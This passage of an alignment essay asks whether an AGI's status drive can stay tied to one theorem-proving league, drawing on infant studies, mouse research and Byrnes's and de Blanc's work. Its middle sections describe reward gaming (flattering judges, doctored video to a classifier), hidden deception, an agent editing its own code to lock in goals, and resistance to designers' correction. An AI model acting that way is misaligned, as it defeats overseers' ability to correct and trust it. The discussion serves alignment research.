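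Two other objections concern how much status explains. The first is that the theory can fit opposite choices after the fact. If a man spends the evening with his friends, he improves his standing among them, and if he stays at work, he improves his standing there. A defender answered that the theory still predicts something, because most possible actions would leave a person's status unchanged or lower it. The second objection is that people have arranged their institutions to suit the drive. Schools, armies and companies motivate their members with titles and ceremonies, so it isn't surprising that a status drive still seems to work well inside them.

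### What infants expect when two agents collide

If natural selection prepared people to understand rank, infants might show some sign of this before they can talk. Thomsen and colleagues (2011), in *Big and Mighty*, looked for such a sign in five experiments with 144 infants. They used a standard method that relies on infants looking longer at events they don't expect.

The infants watched animations of two blocks, one large and one small, each with an eye and a mouth. At first each block crossed a platform alone, in opposite directions, so it appeared to have the goal of reaching the other side. Then both set out at once, met in the middle and bumped into each other three times. In one ending, the small block bowed down and moved aside to let the large one pass, while in the other the large block gave way. The animation then froze, and the experimenters timed how long each infant kept looking.

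Sixteen infants aged 11 to 16 months looked for an average of 20 seconds after the large block gave way and 12 seconds after the small one did. A second experiment compared four age groups of 16 infants each.

| Age | Looking time when the large block yields | Looking time when the small block yields |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6.0 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| 9 months | 11.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds |
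| 10 months | 21.7 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| 12–13 months | 29.0 seconds | 18.0 seconds |

The oldest group showed a clear difference (p = 0.0015). The evidence at ten months is weaker than the averages suggest, because it only just passes the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.048) on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The nine-month-olds' result did not reach that threshold, and the eight-month-olds gave no sign of expecting the large block to win.

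The other three experiments tested more mundane explanations. A large block makes a bigger movement when it bows, so the experimenters showed each block bowing alone. Infants might expect tall things not to fall over, so in another version one block bowed behind the other's back, with no conflict between them. In the last version, one block hid the other from view as before, but the blocks had no faces or goals. The size of the block made no reliable difference to looking time in any of these versions.

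Thomsen and colleagues conclude that infants represent dominance before they can speak, which is a weaker claim than saying the idea is innate. Infants of nine or ten months are too young to have fought for dominance, but some may have watched an older brother or sister take a toy from a smaller child. Thomsen and colleagues answer that a struggle over a toy looks nothing like two blocks on a platform, so an infant would already need an abstract idea of conflicting goals to apply what they learned from one to the other. That seems right, but infants could have learned the abstract idea too, and the change between eight and ten months is compatible with either learning or maturation.

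Size is only one cue, and Mascaro and Csibra (2012) removed it in *Representation of stable social dominance relations by human infants*. Bas and Sebastian-Galles (2021) describe the first two of that paper's four studies in *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance*. In the first, one figure was collecting objects when a second figure of the same size appeared and began taking each object before the first could reach it. The two then competed for a new kind of object. Infants of 12 months expected the earlier winner to win again, but infants of 9 months did not. In the second study, one figure pushed the other out of a walled space, and then the two competed to collect an object. Infants of 15 months expected the pusher to get the object, but infants of 12 months did not.

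In the remaining two studies, Mascaro and Csibra found that infants of 12 and 15 months formed no expectation about pairs they had not seen in conflict, even when they could have inferred the winner from other pairs. They concluded that infants think of dominance as a relation between two particular individuals, not as a property of each individual. A later experiment with puppets found that infants did make such inferences, so this limit may depend on the task. If the limit is real, infants of this age understand that one figure beats another but don't understand that everyone can be placed in a single ranking.

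Bas and Sebastian-Galles came closer to testing status without force. They showed 64 infants two similar-looking actors who both wanted a teddy bear. The actors only touched it and looked at each other until one took it and the other stepped back with her head bent. Then both wanted the same armchair. When the earlier loser got the chair, 18-month-olds watched the screen for 98% of the final scene, compared with 84% when the earlier winner got it. The 15-month-olds watched for about 87% in both cases. Each group had only 16 infants, and the difference between the ages was barely significant (p = 0.047), so the exact age at which the effect appears is uncertain.

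### Does expecting a winner mean wanting to win?

All these infants were spectators. Longer looking suggests that an outcome surprised them, but it doesn't show which outcome they would have preferred or whether they would have wanted to be the winner. Infants can expect an outcome without wanting it, as when they expect an unsupported cup to fall.

Bas and Sebastian-Galles did test for something a little closer to liking. At three points in the experiment, they showed the two actors' faces side by side, and the infants didn't look longer at the winner's face, even after watching her win. *Toddlers’ sensitivity to dominance traits from faces* reports that in earlier work, infants of seven and eight months also looked no longer at dominant faces than at others, although they were sensitive to how trustworthy a face appeared. But looking longer at someone is a poor measure of wanting their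 position, so these results count only slightly against an innate wish for rank.

Thomsen and colleagues also note that toddlers form dominance hierarchies like those of other primates. This is evidence about children's behavior as well as their expectations, but such hierarchies can form without any child wanting rank. If several children want the same toy and the stronger ones usually get it, a stable order will emerge even if they care only about toys.

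The experiments support the less controversial part of Tyre's view. Early in life, children form an abstract idea of who prevails and can apply it to figures unlike anyone they have met. Tyre's view also requires motivation to be attached to that idea, which the experiments didn't test. Byrnes can accept every result, because his theory allows the cortex to learn about dominance within a year. The results also have little to do with prestige, the kind of status most of Tyre's examples involve. An academic's reputation depends on other people's opinion of the work, and the animations don't show characters with opinions of each other.

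The studies do suggest one way an innate circuit could begin to recognize dominance. Relative size is visible and correlates with rank across much of the animal kingdom, so a crude size detector could supply labels to a short-term predictor, as the spider detector does. But infants seem to go beyond crude cues quite soon. They also expect an individual with more allies to win, and *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships based on visual access* reports that at 9 to 12 months they expect this only if the allies can see the conflict. A detector that only counted bystanders would miss that condition.

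### From status in general to one league

If Byrnes is right, evolution specified a response to other people's feelings, and the pursuit of rank arose from that response, along with pride and norm-following. Evolution didn't specify even status in general, so a designer who copied the human drive would find no component for rank that could be narrowed to rank in the league. The designer would have to build that narrower goal separately, and it would need to be more specific than anything the human genome specified.

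Tyre's view is more encouraging, since it implies that a built-in motivation can come to target an abstract idea after the agent has learned it. But in humans that idea is status, which is very broad. Tyre's main evidence that people want status itself is that they seek it in so many forms and settings, including forums their ancestors could not have imagined. A drive like that would respond to the league table, but also to a chemist's praise for a rival system.

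A narrow status drive could still be possible even though the human one is broad. Our ancestors probably benefited from good standing wherever they could get it, so there was little selection pressure to confine the drive to one contest. An AGI designer does have a reason to confine it, and can control what the agent experiences while it learns.

Even so, an agent's concept of rank may broaden by itself. In Mascaro and Csibra's experiments, 12-month-olds expected the winner of one collecting contest to win another, but only the 15-month-olds expected the winner of a pushing contest to win a collecting one. The second task may just have been harder, and the infants' expectations may have had nothing to do with what they wanted. But if an AGI's reward depended on its learned concept of rank, and that concept broadened in this way, success in other contests could produce reward without any change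 to the reward code.

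## Why does a reward for one contest spread to others as the agent learns?

A status drive tied to one contest can spread to others even if the reward code doesn't change. The reward signal may start to arrive in new situations, which is upstream generalization, or the agent may learn to value things that predict the reward or help to get it. Either way, the league agent might begin to care about a research prize.

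### Rewards that come from thinking

Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* that people, unlike most RL programs, can get a reward merely by thinking. In his example, an important person made a puzzling remark an hour ago, and you have only now realised that it was a compliment. You feel the pleasure now, although nothing in the room has changed.

He uses another spider example to explain why brains might work this way. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for having good reason to believe that a spider is nearby but out of sight, which is also dangerous. The two situations are connected only by the many concepts they share. If the brain generalized only downstream of the reward signal, in the critic's estimates, the critic would at first rate the unseen spider as bad because it resembles the seen one. But no negative reward would follow, so the critic would learn to tell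 the two situations apart and stop rating the unseen spider as bad, and people could then stop being bothered by a spider just by closing their eyes.

Byrnes therefore places some of the generalization before the critic, in the short-term predictor, whose output feeds into the reward function. Just thinking of a spider then produces real negative reward, which keeps training the critic to assign negative value to unseen spiders. Similarly, the predictor for the conspecific flag lets thoughts of absent friends affect reward.

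In the league, a judge who looks up from a proof, visibly pleased, is the counterpart of the spider in view. A camera and a classifier can detect that, but they can't detect that a judge at home has decided the proof was clumsy. For the agent to care about that judge's opinion, its reward has to spread from what the code can detect to what the agent only believes. The reward spreads along shared concepts, so it can also spread to the admiration of a prize committee, which shares nearly all its concepts with the admiration of the judges.

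A designer could try leaving the upstream part out. The agent would still work all week for the judging session, because the critic would learn that good proofs lead to pleased judges. But it would care about the judges' opinion only in situations where they would reveal it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes imagines someone who secretly presses a reward button whenever a robot follows the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rules, but to take no pride in following them and to be deceptive and ruthless underneath. If he is right, the mechanism that makes a status drive hard to confine also makes it more than a desire to be seen doing well.

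### Learned value follows whatever pays

The critic learns by a different rule. Byrnes expects something like temporal-difference learning, whose simplest textbook form is

V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + α[*r* + γV(*s*′) − V(*s*)].

Here *s*′ is the situation after *s*, *r* is the reward received on the way there, and α is a learning rate. The critic moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards what actually followed.

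Suppose whenever the agent gets time on a computing cluster, it wins in the league and receives a reward of 1. The value of cluster time climbs towards 1, although the reward code contains nothing about clusters. If the cluster then stops helping, and α is 0.1, each session without a reward removes a tenth of the remaining value. After 20 such sessions, the value is about 0.12.

Byrnes calls the result of this process a desire, meaning a learned concept that was active just before a reward and has come to seem good in itself. A desire lasts only as long as it captures a real pattern in the reward function. This partly protects the designer, because attachments formed by coincidence will wear off, but attachments to things that keep leading to reward will not. Computing time, money, clever collaborators and a reputation that makes judges read a difficult proof patiently all help an entrant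 win. An agent that came to value its reputation among mathematicians at large would keep valuing it, because further experience in the league would confirm that reputation helps it win.

Something similar may happen in people, even when they learn to value something as abstract as another person's state of mind. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States. It proposes that people can learn to connect reward directly with someone else's happiness, not only with a visible cue such as a smile. According to a summary by USC Dornsife, where the researchers work, participants came to care more about a person whose joy had become linked to their own rewards, and the effect lasted even when no rewards were involved.

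On Byrnes's theory, that persistence has two possible explanations. The participants may have acquired a learned value that had not yet faded. Or the winnings may have moved the other person towards "friend" in the compassion/spite circuit, much as he thinks a gift of food does, making that person's happiness rewarding in its own right. The effect should disappear after enough unrewarded trials if the first explanation is correct, but could last if the second is. A designer would want to know which is correct, because an AGI with a copy of the circuit will also have colleagues whose good moods coincide with its victories.

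The two processes reinforce each other. Suppose upstream generalization produces a little real reward when the agent pictures a prize committee's approval. The critic then learns to value whatever tends to precede that thought, such as browsing prize announcements. These new desires lead the agent to spend more time among people who award prizes, where it meets more situations that resemble the league.

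### From the judges' faces to a self-image

Byrnes thinks the pleasure people get from imagined approval is sometimes what they call pride. Someone whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud wearing them even when alone, because at the back of their mind they picture those friends approving.

People may do this without noticing. When someone important to Byrnes praises one of his blog posts, he gets a strong urge to reread it, even though he considers that a waste of time. He eventually concluded that he was imagining the other person reading each paragraph and liking it. He now suspects that when he thinks of a nice turn of phrase, some of his pleasure comes from faintly imagining future readers.

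Pride then affects how people see themselves. Byrnes distinguishes thinking about a pain in one's knee from thinking of oneself as a person with an injured knee, as others might see it. The second kind of thought involves a model of oneself, which is closely associated with how one looks to other people, so it tends to feel good or bad depending on what one's friends and idols admire.

Someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone will probably regard walking as what they really want, and reading as a bad habit, if their friends admire the outdoors and find books embarrassing. If their friends are bookish, they will probably see it the other way round. Byrnes thinks this division affects which desires people try to strengthen and which they fight. A person's reward function responds to their thoughts, so wanting something admirable can itself bring reward, even when friends can't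 see the desire.

This would be useful in the league. Byrnes argues that an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor cannot be motivated by past rewards for being a doctor. Something must make today's chemistry class appealing, and he thinks it is nearly always immediate Approval Reward. An agent working on a three-month proof needs a similar source of motivation. If it is proud of persevering, it could get a little reward every day, well before any judge has seen the work.

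But the agent carries its self-image outside the league. If it takes pride in being the kind of mathematician the judges admire, it is still that mathematician when it helps the chemists. A careless calculation there could hurt its pride even if no judge will ever hear of it. A designer might be glad of the extra care, but less glad if the agent's pride were also hurt by a chemist's remark that a rival system is better at calculations. The binding has failed in either case, because the status drive was supposed to contribute nothing outside the league.

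The audience can change too. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" way, people Bob admires think highly of wine, so he takes it up and feels proud of it. In the "desire-first" way, Bob loves drinking wine. He finds people who know about wine exciting, begins to admire them, and then feels proud of being the sort of person they would admire.

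If the second way is real, what an agent enjoys for non-social reasons helps determine whose approval it wants. An agent that proves theorems well probably dislikes being confused and enjoys understanding things. It may come to admire anyone who explains things clearly, and most such people have nothing to do with the league. The designer can choose whose approval the agent wants at first, but the agent would still gradually find new idols afterwards.

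Byrnes says that some details of the desire-first path are still hazy to him. He supports the whole route from live approval to self-image with introspection and everyday observation, so his case for it is weaker than his case for short-term predictors. But the route does explain why people can be ashamed of things nobody will find out.

### The spread in numbers

A toy predictor illustrates how a reward tied to one contest can spread to others. It has two inputs, whereas a brain would have thousands of inputs and many predictors. It uses the same error-correcting rule as the spider predictor. The input "ranked above others" has weight w₁, and the input "in the league" has weight w₂. Each input is 1 when its concept is active and 0 otherwise. The output is the strength of the status reaction.

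At first, the agent trains only on league wins, each with the label 1. Both concepts are active every time, so the weights settle at 0.5 each, as they did with the smiling judges. A league win now evokes a response of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as the designer intended. But if the agent comes first in a drawing competition, only "ranked above others" is active, and it evokes a response of 0.5 even though the agent was never rewarded for drawing.

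Next, the designer adds wins outside the league, labeled 0. When the agent wins at drawing, the output of 0.5 is too high, so w₁ falls. When it wins in the league, the output is now slightly too low, so both weights rise a little. Over many rounds, w₁ approaches 0 and w₂ approaches 1, reaching about 0.01 and 0.99 after 100 wins of each kind. The drawing competition now produces almost no output, so the reward has stopped spreading to it.

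Then the agent learns about research prizes, scientific priority disputes and how laboratories choose their leaders, and it comes to see the league as one of many contests over who reasons best. This view is reasonable and may help the agent predict what mathematicians do. But the pattern in the world model that used to be active only in the league is now also active for research prizes and leadership posts. When the agent wins a research prize, both inputs are 1, and the response is 0 + 1 = 1.

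| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Response to a league win | Response to a drawing win | Response to a research prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| League wins only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wins elsewhere added, with label 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "In the league" has broadened | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The research prize now evokes twice the response it did before the designer corrected anything. No weight has changed since the second stage, so monitoring the weights would not reveal the problem. A test with drawing competitions would not reveal it either.

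The example makes the designer's task look easier than it is by leaving out defeats. With w₂ at 1, the predictor responds fully whenever the agent is in the league, even when it has just come last. If league defeats also occur, with label 0 and as often as each kind of win, no pair of weights fits all three cases. The best compromise is one third each, which makes the response to a win at drawing half as strong as the response to a league win. A predictor with a third input, "winning in the league", could get every case right by putting all its weight on that input. It would be just as vulnerable to the change in the third stage, because that concept can broaden too.

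### The updating dilemma

Once the predictor's concept has broadened, its designers must choose whether to let it keep learning. Byrnes calls this choice the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If an AGI's innate reactions keep learning from new labels, the agent will eventually reach situations in which the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If the reactions stop learning, the agent's ideas will continue to develop until the old lessons no longer mean what they used to. He finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable, and he admits that he has repeatedly rejected one plan because of the first problem and the next because of the second.

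The effect of continued learning on the league agent depends on where the labels come from. If they come from approval in general, the prize committee's delight produces a label of 1. The predictor has already given 1, so the error is zero and learning doesn't correct the drift to approval outside the league. The same thing happens when no outside label arrives and the reaction serves as its own label. Byrnes attributes some phobias to this loop. The idea of a spider can cause alarm even when the spider is harmless, and since the brain has no independent signal that the alarm was a mistake, encountering thousands of harmless spiders may not cure the phobia.

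Suppose instead that the designer still has a perfect source of labels, which gives 1 for league wins and 0 for prizes. The two kinds of event now activate the same pair of inputs but have opposite labels. If they are equally common, w₂ falls to 0.5, so the agent cares half as much about the league as before and cares about prizes just as much as the league. Correct labels can limit the drive to the league again only if some other active concept, such as these particular judges, still distinguishes the league from everything else.

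An agent can also game real labels. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) divides the AGI's learning between two algorithms. One learns facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other adjusts desires in response to reward, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. Byrnes calls this second process "sculpting", and it makes the agent's desires fit the reward function ever more closely, including the function's mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, one way to get good feedback is to kidnap people's families. Byrnes compares the pressure towards such exploits to a river flowing to the sea, because a designer who blocks one channel will usually have left others open.

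A league agent whose labels come from judges' smiles has gentler ways to earn reward. It could tell jokes, find out which judges smile easily, or choose theorems that make a judge's own research look good. In an extreme case, it could feed the classifier a doctored video. Further learning would strengthen these habits because they produce smiles.

Stopping the updates prevents the agent from learning those tricks, but then the drive depends on a concept that keeps changing. Byrnes regards a concept as a fuzzy bundle of associations that changes with learning, and he compares a motivation system based on one to a building on "shifting sand". When people face an unfamiliar case, they can think about it from several angles and see how their social instincts respond. An AGI with frozen reactions couldn't get new guidance this way. Byrnes isn't sure what it would do. It might form a preference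 almost at random, come to dislike every option, or replace the confused concept with new ones that start out neutral and leave it indifferent.

For the league agent, that last possibility means that a frozen drive can fail in two ways. If the concept of the league broadens, the drive spreads to research prizes. If the agent replaces the concept with a dozen finer ones, about the server, the scoring rules and the judges' personalities, the drive may have nothing left to respond to and stop working inside the arena.

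The concept of "the league" could still drift like this, although it is more definite than "human flourishing" because the league has an address and a list of entrants. Byrnes discusses the hope of finding concepts that aren't fuzzy and doesn't consider it obviously doomed, but he would require such a concept to stay clear in any future that the agent could choose to bring about. The organisers might merge the league with a rival, or three judges might leave and start another with the same rules. Either successor would have a fair claim to be the old league.

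Byrnes also warns that such cases look easier than they are. When people ask whether some odd future counts as human flourishing, they are partly asking whether it seems good to them, so the concept appears to cover new cases well. Similarly, a designer who asks whether a merged competition is "really" the league would consult their own reasons for building the agent, and the predictor has no access to those reasons.

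A league agent could probably work out what its designer would say about a merger, but its status reaction might not match that answer. In Byrnes's architecture, the answer would be a fact in the agent's world model, while the reaction comes from a predictor that responds to whichever concepts are active. Similarly, someone who knows that garden spiders are harmless can still be frightened of them. A reader of Byrnes's essay objected that an AGI might well reason about new situations as people do, and that language models such as Claude Opus already appear to, with moral intuitions they picked up in training. This is a good reply to the claim that an AGI would be helpless in unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't address the status reaction.

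### Goals whose terms change their meaning

Before Byrnes's work, Peter de Blanc (2011) formalized the problem of what happens to an agent's goal when the agent's concepts change, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. (An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world.) He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious which states achieve the goal.

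De Blanc represents the old model as a set of states O₀, and a utility function U assigns each state a number for how desirable it is. The agent then adopts a new model with states O₁. To keep its goal, it needs a map φ that turns each new state into probabilities over the old ones. Applying U to the result gives the new utility function, U ∘ φ. De Blanc chooses φ, together with a second map in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible and both predict the same observations.

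He tried the method on an agent that believes its corridor has four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, but it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five locations. In the best of ten runs, a simple search program matched the new ends with the old ones and the new second and fourth locations with the old second and third. It divided the new middle location about equally between the old second and third. The translated goal gives the new right-hand end a utility of 1 and every other location 0, as common sense would suggest.

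The goal survives partly because the agent can see when it is at the end of the corridor. If it had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the same map would have given a utility of 1 to the new second location and about 0.5 to the new middle one, so a faithful translation would have made the goal broader. An agent in the league can see its place in the table as easily as the end of a corridor. The boundary between the league and neighbouring contests is more like the middle of the corridor, where the agent's observations do less to determine the translation.

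de Blanc calls his own method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models. It also requires both models to be written out as tables of probabilities, and a brain-like AGI's world model would not come in that form. He considers avoiding the whole problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theories change. He rejects this because a reward signal only stands in for what the builders want in the world, and the agent may try to manipulate it. His argument already contains both sides of the updating dilemma.

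Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological crisis in humans*, asked how people cope with such crises. He thinks people who accept modern physics keep their everyday picture of the world and their values, even though in principle they should restate all their values in terms of physics. They add some rules for consulting physics when it is useful, so they can use the theory without deciding which movements of particles count as pain. One reader wondered whether any human had successfully come through an ontological crisis, and another asked what "successfully" would mean.

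Byrnes quotes Dai's remark that losing faith in God is hardly a crisis, since the believer's world also contained the self, other people and dumb matter, and those all remain. By that high standard, the broadening in the toy example is trivial, because the agent has only noticed that the league resembles other contests, and nothing it believed in has disappeared. A change that small might not affect a goal as broad as the welfare of other people, but it might affect a goal that depends on exactly where one category ends.

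Dai's account suggests how a narrow drive could last. The agent could keep its simple early concept of the league alongside the sophisticated one, much as physicists still think of tables as solid, and the drive would stay attached to the early concept. But people keep everyday concepts because they use them constantly, and an agent that had found a better way to think about contests might have little use for the old one.

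### Would the agent guard against drift?

Byrnes's first reply to the dilemma is that an AGI can use foresight to protect the values it cares about. People do this in small ways. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this sort of avoidance "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AGI might have more direct methods, such as breaking into its own code to turn down a learning rate.

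An agent with long-term plans usually has a reason to keep its goals from changing. Byrnes describes a man who is years into a project to prevent nuclear war. He refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he would stop working on disarmament. A league agent that wants to be first next year has a similar reason to avoid anything that would make it lose interest in the league, and perhaps anything that would divide its attention between the league and a dozen other prizes.

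Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* (2023) adds that an agent judges proposed changes to itself by its present values. For example, someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up would not want to be tricked into thinking that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to the ceiling. A commenter replied that humans fail at this all the time.

The moon lover is safe because they can see that the paper circle is not the moon, and cigarettes and the drug are recognisable as threats in the same way. When a concept broadens, the agent may see no threat. The agent in the toy example comes to think of the league and prizes as the same kind of thing, and its reaction to a prize feels like the one it has always had. It doesn't expect to swap one interest for the other. To guard against the change, it would have to know in advance that better understanding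 would move the concept's boundary, and care about where the designer drew that boundary rather than where its own concept now puts it.

Modelling an agent's status drive on Approval Reward would also weaken its reasons to keep that drive narrow. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes argues that agents ordinarily try to preserve their goals because they want particular results. People's wishes about what to want come mostly from Approval Reward, which he thinks creates no particular force for keeping desires as they are. If someone's friends and idols admire people who grow and change, that person will want to change. Similarly, an agent whose judges respect mathematicians with wide interests might be proud to find that it no longer cared only about the league.

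In *Perils*, Byrnes notes that if an AGI locks in its desires, the result depends on which desires it happened to acquire first, and perhaps even on the random numbers used at the start of its training. An agent that began to protect its values after its concept of the league had broadened would protect the broad concept, and it might resist a designer who tried to narrow it.

Byrnes is only moderately confident in foresight. In the staged argument in *Notes*, the pessimist points out that human cultures have drifted a long way by following local incentives, though hardly anyone intended the result. The optimist replies that nobody is in charge of a culture, whereas a single powerful AGI could notice a slow trend in its own behaviour and object to it. That is a fair answer if the AGI would consider the trend bad, but a status-seeker might not see a slow change from caring about one contest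 to caring about several as bad.

### People live with the same dilemma

Byrnes's second reply is that the dilemma would exist even if AGI were impossible, because people's reactions also either keep learning or fall out of date. Humanity has got along somehow, so he thinks it would be silly to conclude that no solution exists. If he has to choose, he mostly prefers to let the reactions keep learning, which he describes as the status quo among humans.

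This is more reassuring for Byrnes's own project than for the league. He hopes for an AGI with something like human decency, which can survive large changes in what it is directed at. A boy who craves the approval of older boys at school may crave that of his colleagues twenty years later, and nobody would say that his wish for approval had failed. Human experience shows that a social drive can keep working as a person's ideas change, but a broad drive can do this by moving from one object to another. A drive tied to the league has to stay where it is, so the same kind of shift would be a complete failure.

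In one respect, a narrow status drive is easier to manage than human values. Byrnes pairs the updating dilemma with a "value drift dilemma". If the programmers lock in the AGI's current values, it can never grow morally, and its values may be brittle when the world changes. If they don't, nobody can predict what it will want. The loss of moral growth is a serious objection to freezing an AGI's idea of cruelty, but a much weaker one to freezing its interest in a theorem-proving league, because nobody needs that interest to mature. The remaining objection is that the frozen interest may be brittle when the world changes.

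A designer could also hope to finish before the drift became serious. Byrnes makes a similar suggestion about an AGI that thinks and shares its conclusions, which might already be helping with the problem before some of the changes that would confuse its values occurred. A league agent that ran for one season would have less time to revise its concepts than one that ran for ten years. But Byrnes adds that careful armchair thinking alone can cause severe changes, even if the outside world stays the same, and a theorem-proving agent spends most of its time thinking this way.

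## Does status stay in one domain in people and animals?

Animals also compete for rank, so their behaviour offers some check on these arguments. But the evidence is easy to misread because the same behaviour can have different causes. Suppose the league agent wins for a whole season and then starts getting its way in arguments with colleagues about software. The colleagues may have seen the league table and begun to defer to the agent. The agent may have become more persistent without caring more about who wins the arguments. Or it may have started to find winning them rewarding.

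The binding is a condition on how the status drive responds, so only a change in what the agent finds rewarding breaks it, not a change in how other people behave or how often the agent gets its way. Researchers can count victories and acts of deference, but they have to infer what a mouse or a person finds rewarding, so most of the evidence concerns deference and behaviour.

### How others treat a winner

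People often defer to someone on one subject because of that person's standing in another. For example, a committee may listen most closely to its richest member on a question that has nothing to do with money. Sociologists call this status generalization. It can happen without any change in the person receiving the deference.

In *Human Status Criteria*, Buss, Durkee and colleagues (2020) give an evolutionary reason to expect status to carry over partly between domains. They argue that people value one another as mates, relatives, trading partners and coalition members, and that natural selection probably shaped separate mechanisms for judging each role. The qualities that matter in these roles overlap only partly. Skill at hunting can raise a man's value in all of them, whereas people may prize bravery more in a comrade than in a trading partner. A reputation should therefore carry over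 between two roles to the extent that both call for the same qualities. Buss and colleagues gathered data from 2,751 people in 14 countries and report criteria for status that may be universal. The paper is about how people award status, not how having it affects a person's motives.

The league agent could hardly avoid this kind of spread, because the table is public and the chemists can read it. They may start praising the agent's chemistry more than it deserves. The status drive stays tied to the league if it doesn't respond to this praise, but each compliment resembles one from a judge and gives the reward another chance to spread.

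An audience can affect animals too. In *Winning and losing in public*, Hirschenhauser, Gahr and Goymann (2013) staged fights between Japanese quail and then returned the birds to their social groups. They report that a familiar audience of both sexes affected the fighters' testosterone, and they claim in their subtitle that audiences "direct future success". A winner might rise in its group because onlookers had seen it win and gave way to it, or because winning in front of them had changed the winner itself. The bird's later rank doesn't show which explanation is right, and neither would mean that the bird had come to care about rank in new situations.

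### Two rankings in one map

*Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*, a review, describes an experiment by Park and colleagues (2020) in which participants learned how supposed entrepreneurs ranked in competence and popularity. The participants then used both attributes to choose partners while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The review concludes that the brain represents people's traits in something like a map, here with competence and popularity as the coordinates, and that this seems to involve the hippocampal formation, which also represents physical space.

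A later imaging experiment, *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space*, used competence and warmth as the axes. Participants learned to navigate to a location in this space from random starting points, and activity in several brain regions tracked distance within it. The experimenters found only partial evidence of a grid-like code, the regular activity pattern the brain uses for physical space.

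A map can combine two rankings without merging them, so the same map could serve a drive that responds to one ranking or a drive that responds to both. Suppose the map places an entrant at 0.9 in the league and 0.2 in chemistry, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A drive that responded only to league standing would give 0.9, even if the entrant became the best chemist in the world. A drive that responded to the average of the two standings would give 0.55 at first and 0.95 after that change.

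*The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* describes a model that keeps rankings separate. One population of neurons estimates an item's rank in one order, and another estimates its rank in a second. Context signals can silence the irrelevant population, and the outputs of both form the combined map. If an AGI's world model worked this way, "standing in the league" could remain a separate signal after the agent had learned a dozen other rankings, but the hardwired circuit would still have to find that signal, which carries no label.

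None of this work measures any of the three kinds of spread. The people in the scanners were judging others and had no rank of their own at stake, so their brain activity doesn't show whether a status drive would use one coordinate or a mixture.

### Winning in a tube, then on ice

The clearest case of success in one contest leading to success in another comes from mice. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance*, used the tube test, in which two mice meet head-on in a narrow tube and one has to push the other out backwards. They found cells in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, that fired when a mouse made an effort in the tube. They could then activate this region with light (optogenetics).

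According to Zhejiang University's *The Secret of “Winner-Effect” revealed by ZJU Scientists* (2017), low-ranking mice given this stimulation won 90% of the time against animals that normally beat them. Afterwards, some mice returned to their old rank, but others kept the new one without further stimulation. Previous winners were also more combative in a different contest, over the only warm corner of a cage with an ice-cold floor. Zhou and colleagues traced the lasting change in rank and its transfer between contests to a connection from the mediodorsal thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the prefrontal region.

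The winner's behaviour spread between two contests that have little in common. Success at pushing a rival along a tube helped a mouse hold a warm spot. But a cold mouse wants a warm corner even if it has no rivals, so the second contest doesn't test whether the mouse had come to care more about rank. Hailan Hu, who led the research, said that the stimulation increased perseverance and drive, not aggressiveness as such. A more persistent mouse would win both contests without valuing victory more. Its opponents may also have learned to give way, if they were cage mates that had already lost to it in the tube.

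Confidence alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose an animal enters a contest when

P(win) · *R* − *C* > 0,

where *R* is the reward for winning and *C* is the cost of competing. Let *R* be 1 and *C* be 0.4. An animal that gives itself a 30% chance expects −0.1 and stays out, while one that gives itself a 60% chance expects 0.2 and goes in. The second animal behaves as if it wanted victory more, but *R* is the same for both. In the same way, a league agent could grow bolder in chemistry after a good season because it expected its ideas to work, and its interest in chemistry could still come entirely from curiosity.

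Other researchers have confirmed that the thalamic circuit matters for competition. Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*, studied male mice that were strangers to each other, so habits of deference between cage mates are a less likely explanation for the results. They also identified the mediodorsal thalamus as a hub, but the connection they traced runs to a neighbouring part of the cortex. The circuit had become stronger in high-ranking males and weaker in low-ranking ones. This supports the circuit's role in winning, but is much weaker evidence of carry-over from one kind of contest to another.

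For people, the idea is still speculation. Zhejiang University quotes Hu suggesting that athletes might play a video game before a serious match, so that winning it would build their confidence. If that worked, it would be another example of a change in P(win).

### Mice that have to win at home

The best evidence for containment comes from the California mouse, which forms lasting male-female pairs and defends a territory. In one experiment, researchers let males win their first fights against smaller, mildly sedated intruders, then matched each male with a larger stranger that had already won a fight. Males with three earlier wins were more likely to beat this opponent. Biologists call this a winner effect. *Behavioral and Neuroendocrine Plasticity in the Form of Winner and Loser Effects* (Rieger, Fuxjager and colleagues, 2019) attributes such effects to a greater willingness to fight,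 since the winners haven't become faster or stronger.

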